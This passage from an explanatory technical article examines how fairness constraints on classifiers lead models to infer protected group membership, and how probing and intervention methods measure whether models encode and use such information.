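| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 80 | 20 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.8 | 80 | 20 |

The unconstrained rule accepts types A, B and C because people of each type have a chance above one half of being qualified. It accepts 180 of the 200 people in group 0 but only 120 of the 200 in group 1.

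For types A and B, Δ is 0.2/0.5 − 0.8/0.5 = −1.2. For types C and D, it is +1.2. Any multiplier between 1/6 and 1/4 brings the gap to zero. With a multiplier of 0.2, the cut-off is 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.62 for types A and B, and 0.38 for types C and D. Type A passes with 0.9 and type C with 0.6, while types B and D fail, so the rule accepts 100 people from each group.

Types B and C are equally qualified, and the rule treats them differently only because most people of type B belong to group 0 and most people of type C belong to group 1. The 20 people of type B who belong to group 1 lose their places because they resemble members of group 0. Nobody gains a place, and group 1's selection rate falls from 60% to 50%, so equal rates don't show that the disadvantaged group is better off.

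A rule that uses only η, without estimating the group, must treat types B and C alike. Together these types contain 100 people from each group, so the decision about them cannot change the gap. The gap therefore depends only on types A and D, which have opposite mixes of the two groups, so parity requires the rule to accept both or reject both. The most accurate option is to accept all 400 applicants, which defeats the purpose of screening.

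| Rule | Group 1 selected | Group 0 selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint (accepts A, B and C) | 60% | 90% | 68.75% |
| Best fair rule that knows each applicant's group | 60% | 60% | 65.75% |
| Best fair rule that sees only the features (accepts A and C) | 50% | 50% | 63.75% |
| Best fair rule that looks only at η (accepts everyone) | 100% | 100% | 61.25% |

The second row is based on the assumption that the chance of being qualified depends only on type. That rule accepts types A, B and C in group 1. In group 0 it accepts type A and 40% of types B and C, chosen by lottery. Estimating the group therefore closes about half of the accuracy gap between a rule that ignores group membership and one that is given it.

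### Hair length and graduate admissions

The best-known demonstration of this behaviour is *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017). It examines methods that, like the fairness regulariser, use the protected attribute only during training.

Their first experiment simulated 2,000 job applicants, half of them women. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, and men had 11 years on average while women had 5. Women also had longer hair on average. The researchers then trained a classifier with Zafar and colleagues' fairness constraint. The classifier brought women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by favouring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old process would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men with too little experience.

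Hair length doesn't help predict who is qualified, so it leaves η(x) unchanged, and using it wouldn't improve the accuracy of a model without a fairness constraint. But it makes q(x) a more accurate estimate of group membership, and the fair rule uses q(x). Lipton and colleagues point out that this gives developers an incentive to add features that predict the group even if they don't predict the outcome. This is the clearest sense in which training for equal results, rather than accuracy, rewards a model for inferring groups.

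The second experiment used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. Little in the data revealed gender. Given a random woman and a random man, a model trained to predict gender would rank the woman as more likely to be female only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

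Even this weak signal affected the decisions. Among the applicants whose results the fairness constraint changed, those with features more typical of men tended to lose a place and those with features more typical of women tended to gain one. Five of the 43 applicants who lost a place were women, and all five had features more typical of men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) notes that such a method favours applicants in sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This puts women who want to enter male-dominated fields at a disadvantage, even though the method is meant to help women.

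Lipton and colleagues conclude that openly using a separate cut-off for each group has several technical advantages. It is at least as accurate for any given pair of selection rates, it keeps the more qualified members of each group ahead of the less qualified, and a developer can set it up so that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a place. The researchers leave open when such a policy would be lawful or just.

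### From experiments to proofs

*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017), published six months before the hair-length experiment, gives a formula of the same form as the one above, in which the cut-off moves up or down with the probability that a person belongs to the protected group. The paper also shows that the fairness constraint reduces accuracy only slightly if the features reveal little about the group, or if the people likely to be qualified are not mostly those likely to belong to one group.

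Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, proved the result for exact parity and any number of groups. Their proof assumes that the data contain no ties that would require a lottery. They write that the best classifier "tries to guess" the protected attribute to set its threshold.

The guess about group membership has to be a probability. Gaucher and colleagues note that parity generally fails if a developer assigns everyone to their most likely group and then applies the rule for known groups. In the worked example, the developer would assign types A and B to group 0 and types C and D to group 1. The rule would then accept all of types A and C and 40% of type B, or 66% of group 0 and 54% of group 1.

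For two groups, they also show that the problem with a hidden attribute can be converted into one with a known attribute. The conversion sorts people into two sets by whether their features are more common in group 1 or group 0, and treats these sets as the groups. It gives more weight to people whose features differ more in frequency between the original groups. In the example, types A and B form one set and types C and D the other. Parity then means accepting equal numbers from each set, and the best rule accepts the better-qualified type from each. The rule meets a quota for people who resemble each group, which also equalises outcomes for the real groups.

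In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) studied models that predict a number, such as a salary, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. For these models, demographic parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. They proved that the most accurate fair prediction for a person depends only on η(x) and Δ(x), where η(x) is now the best prediction without a fairness constraint. No simple formula for combining the two is known.

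They also proved a result about all predictions that meet parity, including inaccurate ones. If the features never reveal the group with certainty and the unconstrained predictions differ between the groups, such predictions must score some people no higher than others in their own group who have a lower η. The short-haired women in the hiring simulation are one example. A developer who hides the attribute and insists on parity cannot avoid such cases by choosing a better algorithm.

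*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) finds that the best rule keeps the same form when a gap between groups is allowed, up to a chosen limit. A tighter limit requires a multiplier at least as large, so the estimated group carries at least as much weight in the decision. Each further reduction of the same size in the gap also lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. If trained models behave like the best rule, their decisions should depend more on the estimated group as developers demand smaller gaps, and experiments can test this.

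### Methods that train a group predictor outright

Menon and Williamson propose training one model to estimate η(x) and another to estimate q(x), then using the formula to combine the two estimates. A developer can change the balance between accuracy and fairness by changing λ, without retraining either model. On a German credit dataset, with age as the protected attribute, this method did about as well as the constraint from the hair-length experiment, and better where the fairness requirement was strict.

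Later methods apply the same idea to finished models. LinearPost, an algorithm from Xian and Zhao's *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), adjusts a model's outputs without changing the model itself. If the protected attribute is unavailable when the model makes decisions, the developer trains a separate model to predict it. LinearPost then adds a correction to each possible decision, based on the predicted group probabilities. It guarantees fairness only if those probabilities match the true shares of each group among the relevant sets of people.

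Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, measure how much additional accuracy a classifier loses when the group attribute is hidden from it. They trace this loss to errors in predicting the group. If the fairness requirement is too strict, the loss may become so large that the classifier's predictions are no longer useful.

These methods infer group membership in a visible component with its own outputs, which an auditor could inspect and a court could ask about. A single network trained with a fairness regulariser may learn to do something similar, but no part of it is labelled as a group predictor.

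### What changes under equalised odds

Equalised odds compares the groups separately among qualified and unqualified people, so two estimates take the place of q(x). For the true-positive rate, the estimate is the chance that a qualified person with features x belongs to group 1. For the false-positive rate, it is the same chance for an unqualified person.

Menon and Williamson derived the rule for equality of opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates. It takes this form:

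accept if η(x) × (2 + λΔ₁(x)) > 1

Δ₁(x) is calculated like Δ(x), but only among qualified people. The group estimate now multiplies η(x) instead of shifting the cut-off by a fixed amount, so it matters less for people who are unlikely to be qualified. Hou and Zhang show that the sign of Δ₁(x) corresponds to the best guess of a qualified person's group.

Full equalised odds adds a second correction for unqualified people, with its own multiplier. Xian and Zhao point out that this requires a model that predicts group and qualification jointly, because neither is known when the decision is made.

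Suppose that in the worked example the qualified and unqualified members of each type have the same mix of groups. The rule that accepts types A and C then has nearly equal true-positive rates (62% in group 1 and 60% in group 0), but its false-positive rates are 36% and 26%. The most accurate rule under equalised odds accepts everyone of type C, 88% of type A, 26% of type B and nobody of type D, with an accuracy of 62.7%. This rule also relies on a group estimate, because it treats types B and C very differently even though they are equally qualified. It has to choose among members of types A and B by lottery because the example has only four types.

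Equalised odds and demographic parity differ most when predictions are very good. A perfect model already satisfies equalised odds, so it needs no correction and no group estimate, but it can still violate demographic parity. Better data can therefore remove the incentive to infer groups under equalised odds but not under demographic parity.

### The best rule and the trained model

These proofs all describe the best possible rule when η(x) and q(x) are known exactly. A real model learns from limited data, may be unable to represent this rule, and may end training with a worse one. A regulariser with a modest weight leaves part of the gap, and its penalty usually measures average scores, which only approximate selection rates.

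The experiments by Lipton and colleagues show how far training can fall short. On the admissions data, the unconstrained model selected women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The fairness constraint could raise this to 77.6% at most, whereas separate cut-offs reached nearly 100% with less than one percentage point of lost accuracy. The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The figures are the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's:

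| Dataset (protected attribute) | No constraint | Fairness constraint | Separate cut-offs, same accuracy as the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (gender) | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing (marital status) | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default (gender) | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee turnover (marital status) | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer turnover (marital status) | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The constraint made the ratio slightly worse on two of the datasets. Lipton and colleagues attribute such failures to the approximations in this method. The method also trains fairly simple classifiers, whereas large neural networks can represent far more complicated rules and may come closer to the best one. Lohaus and colleagues later studied this question in image classifiers.

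A model can also reach parity without following the most accurate rule. Xian and Zhao note that parity holds if the network's representation has the same distribution in every group.

The worked example has two simple representations of this kind. One merges type A with type D, and type B with type C. Each merged pair contains 100 people from each group, so the representation contains no information about membership. Because 62.5% of people in the first pair and 60% in the second are qualified, the best classifier accepts everyone, with an accuracy of 61.25%. The other representation merges A with C, and B with D. It also contains no information about membership, and a classifier that accepts only A and C reaches 63.75%, the same as the best fair rule. It still reduces accuracy in other uses, because an employer who later wanted only the strongest candidates could not tell type A from type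 C.

The second representation also makes it harder to find inferred groups inside a model. To produce it, the network must separate type B from type C, which are equally qualified and differ only in their likely group. A probe on the merged representation would not detect group membership, even though the estimate of it had already determined who was accepted.

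## How group information inside a model is measured

To find out whether a trained model estimates people's groups, as the most accurate fair rule generally does, researchers train probes on its representations.

### Training a probe

The researcher freezes the finished model so that its internal settings no longer change. Suppose 5,000 applicants have stated their gender. The researcher runs their applications through the model and records each application's representation at one layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict gender from 4,000 of these representations and tests its accuracy on the remaining 1,000. This can be repeated for every layer.

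The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number h in the representation by a weight w, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a probability with a fixed function σ:

P(woman) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Training the probe adjusts only its weights and the constant b. Many classifiers end with a step of the same form, so a linear probe on the last representation tests whether gender is encoded in a way that this step could use.

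The probe's score has to be compared with a baseline. If 90% of the applicants are men, a probe that always answers "man" is right 90% of the time. A score well above the baseline shows that the layer contains information about gender.

### Why probe accuracy can mislead

A powerful probe can learn a task with little help from the model's representations. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on a real task and a meaningless one in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the meaningless task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word.

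| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The larger probe was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, still describes it as a check on probe accuracy. For CVs, a similar check could be to assign each college a random group and measure how well the probe learns the assignment.

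Probes can score highly even on untrained layers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. Probes still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the fully trained model. Random layers mix the information in the input without destroying it, so a probe can often recover it.

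Training can also leave a model with information that its task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these models still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's accuracy was 82.9% when the model's training sentences had mixed tenses.

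Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of model from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Developers often build fair classifiers from pretrained models too, so a probe may find gender information in them that the fairness training did not create.

### Measuring how easily a probe learns

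Two probes may reach the same accuracy even though one needs far more examples than the other. Voita and Titov introduced minimum description length probing, which accounts for this difference by measuring how well a probe compresses the group labels.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the model's representations of 1,000 people, but only the sender knows each person's group. The sender wants to transmit the group labels in as few bits as possible. Without using the representations, the sender needs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of groups. This uniform code takes n × log₂ K bits for n people, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 people in two groups.

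A probe can shorten the message, because a label to which it gives probability p costs only −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 50% costs one bit, and one with a probability of 93% costs about 0.1 bits. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. If the first block contains t₁ labels, the total is:

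code length = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label given representation)

The sum covers all the later labels. The final measure is:

compression = (n × log₂ K) ÷ code length

Here is an invented example with two models:

| Labels in the block | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Next 100 | 40 bits | 90 bits |
| Next 300 | 60 bits | 160 bits |
| Last 500 | 50 bits | 50 bits |
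| Code length | 250 bits | 400 bits |
| Compression | 4 | 2.5 |

By the last block, the probes predict equally well, so comparing their final accuracy might show no difference. But the probe on model A needed fewer examples to reach that accuracy, so group membership is more extractable from model A.

On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe scored higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer represents random tags better. But the code for the random tags was much longer, at 302,000 bits against 173,000. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. They also tested a version that counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's own weights, and the results were similar. The method is still in use, for example in *Enhancing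 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), and the experiments on text classifiers discussed below use it too.

Compression has no absolute meaning either, because it depends partly on the sizes of the groups. If 90% of people belong to one group, a code that uses only this imbalance, and no information about individuals, needs about 469 bits for 1,000 labels, which is a compression of 2.1. Compression figures are therefore comparable only for the same people and the same labels.

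### The limit on what training can add

A model computes its representation from its input, so the representation cannot contain more information about a person's group than the input does. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If X is the input and R the representation, then:

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; X)

The mutual information I(S; R) measures how much knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the group S. It equals H(S) − H(S | R), where H is uncertainty in bits. For two equally large groups, H(S) is one bit. If 0.3 bits of uncertainty remain once R is known, R contains 0.7 bits of information about the group.

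The limit assumes a reader who already knows every statistical connection between applications and groups. Training can teach a model facts about the population, such as that a certain surname is common in one group, but it cannot add a clue about the applicant's gender to an application that contains none.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that if a language model gives every sentence a different representation, a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language but nothing about the model. Each sentence could in principle be reconstructed from its representation, so the representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They also reject Hewitt and Liang's preference for weaker probes, because the strongest probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. They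 accept, however, that a model can make information easier to extract, and recommend that future work measure how easy extraction is.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to what a particular reader can compute. It uses the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which contains the enemy's plans whether or not anyone can decipher it, but is useful only after decryption. In this sense, processing can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features that a program computes from raw data. These features add no new information, but they can make existing information more usable.

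A viewer could judge a person's age from a photograph, but a linear probe on the raw pixels may do badly. A trained network might condense the same evidence into a few numbers from which the probe can read age. Training might also stop the network from discarding evidence between layers. So if a probe improves after fairness training, people's group membership has become easier to read from the model, but the model has not learned anything about them that was missing from the input.

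This matters because the classifier's last step is about as simple as a linear probe, so it can use only information that earlier layers have made easy to extract.

### Floors, ceilings and a re-analysis of chatbot users

Sometimes the input is so revealing that a probe's success shows little about the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input achieves without the model. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share that a probe recovers is:

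share of headroom = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the probe score is 80%, the share is two thirds, because the probe gains 20 of the 30 points between floor and ceiling. If the floor were 80%, the same probe score would give no evidence of group information beyond what the simple description already provides.

Garg applied this to *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a study of what a chatbot represents about its users. The study probed Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations with reliable labels were not available, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write conversations in which a user with a given trait talks to an assistant. They then added an unfinished sentence,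 such as "I think the gender of this user is", and trained linear probes on the model's representation of the sentence's last word. Accuracy reached 94% to 98%, and generally rose in later layers. They took the rise as a sign that the probes were not just detecting the wording of the conversation.

Garg's floor was a classifier that counted words, pairs of words and short strings of letters in the same conversations, without any language model.

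| Trait | Chance | Wording alone | Best probe on the model | Wording alone, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 25% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender (two groups) | 50% | 92% | 94% | 76% |
| Education (three levels) | 33% | 97% | 96% | no data |
| Socioeconomic status (three levels) | 33% | 96% | 97% | 90% |

All four probe scores are within the margin of error of the floor. The wording of the user's messages alone was enough for 91% to 98% accuracy. The lower figures in the last column suggest that part of the signal came from the writing style of the model that produced the conversations, rather than from the trait itself.

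Garg does not conclude that Llama has no internal representation of its user. The conversations were written to display each trait, so a probe had almost no room to outperform a prediction based on wording alone. A fair test would need conversations whose wording does not reveal the trait. The same comparison can also support the claim that a model represents something beyond wording. In another study that Garg re-analysed, probes trained to tell true from false statements about numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where wording alone did no better than chance.

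### Comparing two models on the same people

To test whether fairness training makes gender easier to read from a model, a researcher can compare a fair model with an ordinary one on the same applications. The floor and the ceiling depend on the inputs and the labels, so they are the same for both models. If a probe scores 80% on the ordinary model and 90% on the fair one, clues to gender in the applications' wording cannot explain the difference.

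The size of the change is still hard to interpret because it depends on the floor. With a ceiling of 95%, the share of headroom rises from 25% to 75% if the floor is 75%, and from 57% to 86% if the floor is 60%.

Probe scores must come from the same people to be comparable, because the reference points shift with the data. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, and tested them on two kinds of data. The probe's score fell from 0.64 on the first kind to 0.40 on the second because the second contained less information about group membership, not because the representation was worse. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

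Comparing the two models may not reveal a real difference if the floor is already 98%, because both will score close to 100%. The models should also start from the same pretrained weights and train for equally long. Otherwise, the extra training, rather than the fairness penalty, could explain the change. Chance also affects each training run, so a single pair of models is weak evidence.

### Testing whether the model uses the information

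None of these measures shows that group membership affects a decision. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) make this point about models that read chest X-rays in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. Earlier research had found that a probe could predict patients' race from such a model's last representation, and concluded that the model probably used race in its diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues reply that a successful probe is a necessary but not sufficient condition for the model to be using race. The model's last step might give the group signal no weight, as in the earlier example with two numbers.

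To test whether a model uses group information, researchers usually intervene by removing the signal, replacing it inside the model, or changing the input. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a recent shift in research from probes that only find correlations to these interventions.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a language model, could still predict words after information was removed from it. The researchers repeatedly trained linear probes for a property and deleted the directions in the representation that the probes relied on. (The same technique can also remove group information from a model, as described below.) Because any deletion might damage the model, they compared the results with those from deleting the same number of random directions. Before the deletions, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

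| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest answer | Words correct after removing the property | Words correct after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could easily detect both part of speech and the start of a phrase in BERT. BERT relied heavily on part of speech, but removing information about where phrases start did not hurt its performance. Across the six properties they studied, they found no relationship between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance to BERT, though six properties are too few to rule one out.

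Chen and colleagues changed the signal instead of deleting it, by pushing Llama-2-Chat's representation towards one value of a user trait or the opposite one while the model answered questions. For each trait, they used 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. GPT-4 then matched the two answers to the two kinds of user, and was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the trait. In one case, the model first listed both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

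This is better evidence than the probe scores that the model has a picture of the user, because a word-counting classifier cannot explain why the answers changed. But the researchers chose how strongly to push the representation based on the effect it had, and an ordinary conversation may move it much less. The experiment therefore shows that the model can act on the signal, but not how much it normally does. Also, the directions that were best for reading a trait were not the best for changing answers. For gender, they succeeded on 80% of the questions, compared with 93% for directions found at the end of the user's message.

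A model may barely respond to group information even when its input states the group. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) asked the language model Mistral-7B to predict how groups of Americans answer survey questions. A probe on one small component of the model came 21% to 31% closer to the real answers than the model's own predictions did. But replacing the entire description of the group in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their average error. Robbani also copied internal signals from one group's prompt into another's. This affected the answers most clearly for a combination of traits that the model represented comparatively poorly.

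The corresponding test for a fair classifier is to change the group signal and check whether its decisions change. If the model adjusts its cut-off for each person's estimated group, removing that estimate should bring back the gap between the groups' selection rates.

Such a test can change too much information or too little. Deleting the directions that predict gender may also delete information about experience, if the two are correlated, and the decisions could then change because the model lost the information about experience. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the deleted property back as a separate input and retraining its last step. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the earlier drop. Swapping only the first name on a CV can change too little, because the model may still infer gender from hobbies and previous jobs.

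An edit can also be made at too late a layer to have any effect. If earlier layers have already used the group estimate to merge types of applicant, as in the worked example above, the merged representation has no group signal left to delete.

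## Image classifiers trained to select groups at equal rates

In the most direct test of whether fairness training teaches a model to infer groups, Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of faces, with progressively stronger penalties for unequal selection rates across classifiers. They measured how easily a probe could read the protected attribute from each classifier, then tested whether the classifiers' decisions depended on that attribute.

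### The design

CelebA is a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Lohaus and colleagues used nine of these labels: attractive, bags under eyes, bangs, black hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, male, smiling and young. In each experiment, the classifier predicted one trait, the target, and a second trait served as the protected attribute. Nine traits give 72 such pairs. Discrimination law does not protect people based on whether they have bangs, but the statistical problem is the same for any pair.

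The classifier was ResNet50, a standard image network whose last representation contains 2,048 numbers. It computed a raw score f(x) for each photograph x and output "yes" if the score was above zero. Training used the fairness regulariser introduced earlier, which converts each raw score to a number between 0 and 1 and averages these numbers within each group. The penalty is λ times the squared gap between the groups' averages.

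For each pair, the researchers trained networks with twelve values of λ, from 0 (an ordinary classifier) to 30. All the networks started from the same kind of pretrained network and followed the same training schedule, so extra training cannot explain a difference between them. The researchers used the group labels only to compute the penalty, and the finished networks received only the photograph as input.

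A very strong penalty can make a network give almost everybody the same answer, which satisfies parity but is useless. Lohaus and colleagues therefore discarded any network that kept less than a quarter of the ordinary classifier's advantage in accuracy over a constant answer. If a constant answer is right 60% of the time and the ordinary classifier is right 80% of the time, a fair network had to reach 65%.

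Finally, they froze each remaining network and trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from its last representation.

### Probe accuracy rose with the penalty

To test whether probe accuracy rose with λ, the researchers used Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of networks:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Twelve networks form 66 pairs. If the network with the larger λ has the higher probe accuracy in 60 pairs and the lower in 6, τ is (60 − 6) ÷ 66, or 0.82. A τ of 1 means that probe accuracy rose with every increase in λ.

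Lohaus and colleagues found a positive τ for 71 of the 72 combinations of target and protected attribute, and 62 of those were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in 72 tests. The one negative value was small (−0.11) and not significant.

When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender, probe accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points to about 98%. A network trained specifically to predict gender was also about 98% accurate, so the fair network had made gender about as easy to read as it could be.

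The size of the rise depended heavily on the target. These are the largest increases in probe accuracy for gender over the ordinary classifier:

| Target | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 20.1 |
| Smiling | 18.1 |
| Bangs | 11.4 |
| Bags under eyes | 10.1 |
| Attractive | 9.0 |
| Black hair | 7.6 |
| High cheekbones | 7.5 |
| Young | 2.9 |

The photographs already showed gender clearly. Detecting eyeglasses makes little use of that information, so an ordinary classifier has little need to keep it in its last layer. Training the classifier to equalise outcomes favours keeping it, because the network's final step can add points for one gender only if gender is easy to read from that layer. The linear probe measures how easily it can be read.

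The researchers repeated the test with a second dataset, FairFace, a smaller network and two other fairness methods. FairFace has 108,501 photographs labelled by gender, race and age. One of the methods penalised the absolute gap instead of the squared gap. The other was massaging, the relabelling method described earlier, which adds no penalty.

| Network | Method | Dataset | Combinations in which probe accuracy rose with fairness strength |
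|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Squared gap | CelebA | 71 of 72 |
| ResNet50 | Squared gap | FairFace | 8 of 8 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | Squared gap | CelebA | 38 of 40 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | Absolute gap | CelebA | 33 of 40 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | Relabelling | CelebA | 20 of 24 |

On FairFace, ResNet50's largest increases were 8 to 10 points for gender and 3 to 6 points for race, which the researchers had reduced to white and non-white. The relabelling results were the least consistent. In one combination, probe accuracy fell significantly as the relabelling became stronger (τ = −0.71), so the effect is a strong tendency with exceptions.

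### A network with an explicit gender output

A rise in probe accuracy does not show that the network uses gender. To test whether it does, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that uses gender explicitly and compared its decisions with those of the fair networks.

Their network has two outputs, or heads, which share the same last representation. One head, f, predicts the target. The other, g, predicts the protected attribute, and its training keeps most of its answers close to 0 or 1. The fair score combines them:

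F(x) = f(x) + a₁ × g(x) + a₂

Suppose g is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, a₁ is 2 and a₂ is −1. A man with a target score of 0.5 then gets 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5, so the answer is "yes". A woman with the same target score gets 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, so the answer is "no". Men need a target score above −1 to get a "yes", and women need one above 1. The classifier therefore applies a separate cut-off to each inferred gender, which is close to the most accurate fair rule.

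Both heads are weighted sums of the same 2,048 numbers, so their combination is a weighted sum too. The developer can add the two sets of weights and keep only the result. The merged network has a single output and the same architecture as an ordinary classifier, so inspecting its structure would not reveal the gender predictor that its designers included.

The two-headed network was also better at reaching parity. The researchers counted for how many of eight targets each method could shrink the gap between men and women by a given amount:

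| Method | Gap reduced by 50% | Gap reduced by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Relabelling | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Regulariser | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

For "attractive", the regulariser could not reduce the gap much below 10 percentage points, however large λ was. Where the methods reached the same gap, they were about equally accurate. When the gap for "attractive" was halved, the two-headed network and the regularised one both classified 80.2% of photographs correctly, and the relabelled one 79.9%. The separate cut-offs of Lipton and colleagues, which require each person's true gender, achieved 79.6%, so inferring gender from a face did not measurably reduce accuracy compared with using the true gender.

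### Rebuilding one network from another

If a regularised network corrects for inferred gender, the two-headed network should be able to imitate it. Lohaus and colleagues searched for the values of a₁ and a₂ that best reproduced a regularised network's decisions. They could adjust only these two numbers, because both heads had already been trained separately from the regularised network.

Two networks trained in the same way from different random starting points disagree about some photographs, so a retrained regularised network served as the baseline for judging the imitation. For "attractive", the two-headed network matched the original regularised network about as closely as the retrained one did, at every value of λ.

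The researchers then ran the calculation in reverse. They subtracted a multiple of the gender estimate from the regularised network's score:

recovered score = r(x) − b₁ × g(x) − b₂

Here r(x) is the score of the regularised network. The recovered decisions matched an ordinary classifier's decisions about as closely as a second ordinary classifier's did. The fairness training had left the network's predictions of the target mostly intact and added a shift that depended on gender, and subtracting that shift undid the training.

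The match was sometimes less close. For "young", decisions recovered from the fair ResNet50 networks fell short of the retraining standard. For "smiling", relabelled networks with the strongest correction were slightly harder to imitate.

Lohaus and colleagues suggest a reason for the resemblance. A regularised network has to balance the groups while keeping its prediction error low. It adds the least error by changing only its least confident predictions, which are those near the cut-off. Relabelling also starts with the people closest to the cut-off, and moving the cut-off for each gender affects the same people.

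### Changing the inferred gender

The researchers used the close imitation to estimate how often gender decides the result. For each person in the test set, they kept the target score the same and replaced the gender estimate with the typical value for the other gender.

In the fairest regularised networks for "attractive", swapping the network's estimate of a person's sex changed the answer for up to 30% of people. Retraining with a new random starting point changed only about 7% of answers. The share changed by the swap rose steadily as the gap between men's and women's selection rates shrank, and it reached 35% for relabelling with the smaller network. An ordinary classifier calls women attractive more often than men, so the fair networks compensate by raising men's scores. Swapping the estimate therefore changed some women's answers from "no" to "yes" and some men's from "yes" to "no".

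The result for "smiling" was much weaker. The ordinary classifier's gap was only about 15 points, and the regulariser reduced it to about 10. Few answers changed when Lohaus and colleagues swapped the inferred gender, and they write that in such cases it is hard to tell whether disparate treatment is occurring. Yet probe accuracy for gender rose by 18 points for this target. A developer who relied on the probe alone would have wrongly expected gender to matter far more for "smiling" than for "attractive".

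The swap has two weaknesses as evidence. First, it was done in the two-headed imitation rather than the regularised network, and two networks can make the same decisions by different calculations. Applying the deletion described earlier to the regularised network's own last layer would be a stricter test. Second, the swap leaves the target score unchanged, and that score may itself depend on features linked to gender, such as make-up. Still, for "attractive", the imitation, the recovery and the swap all suggest that the network uses gender, and it is difficult to explain all three otherwise.

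### The argument under Title VII

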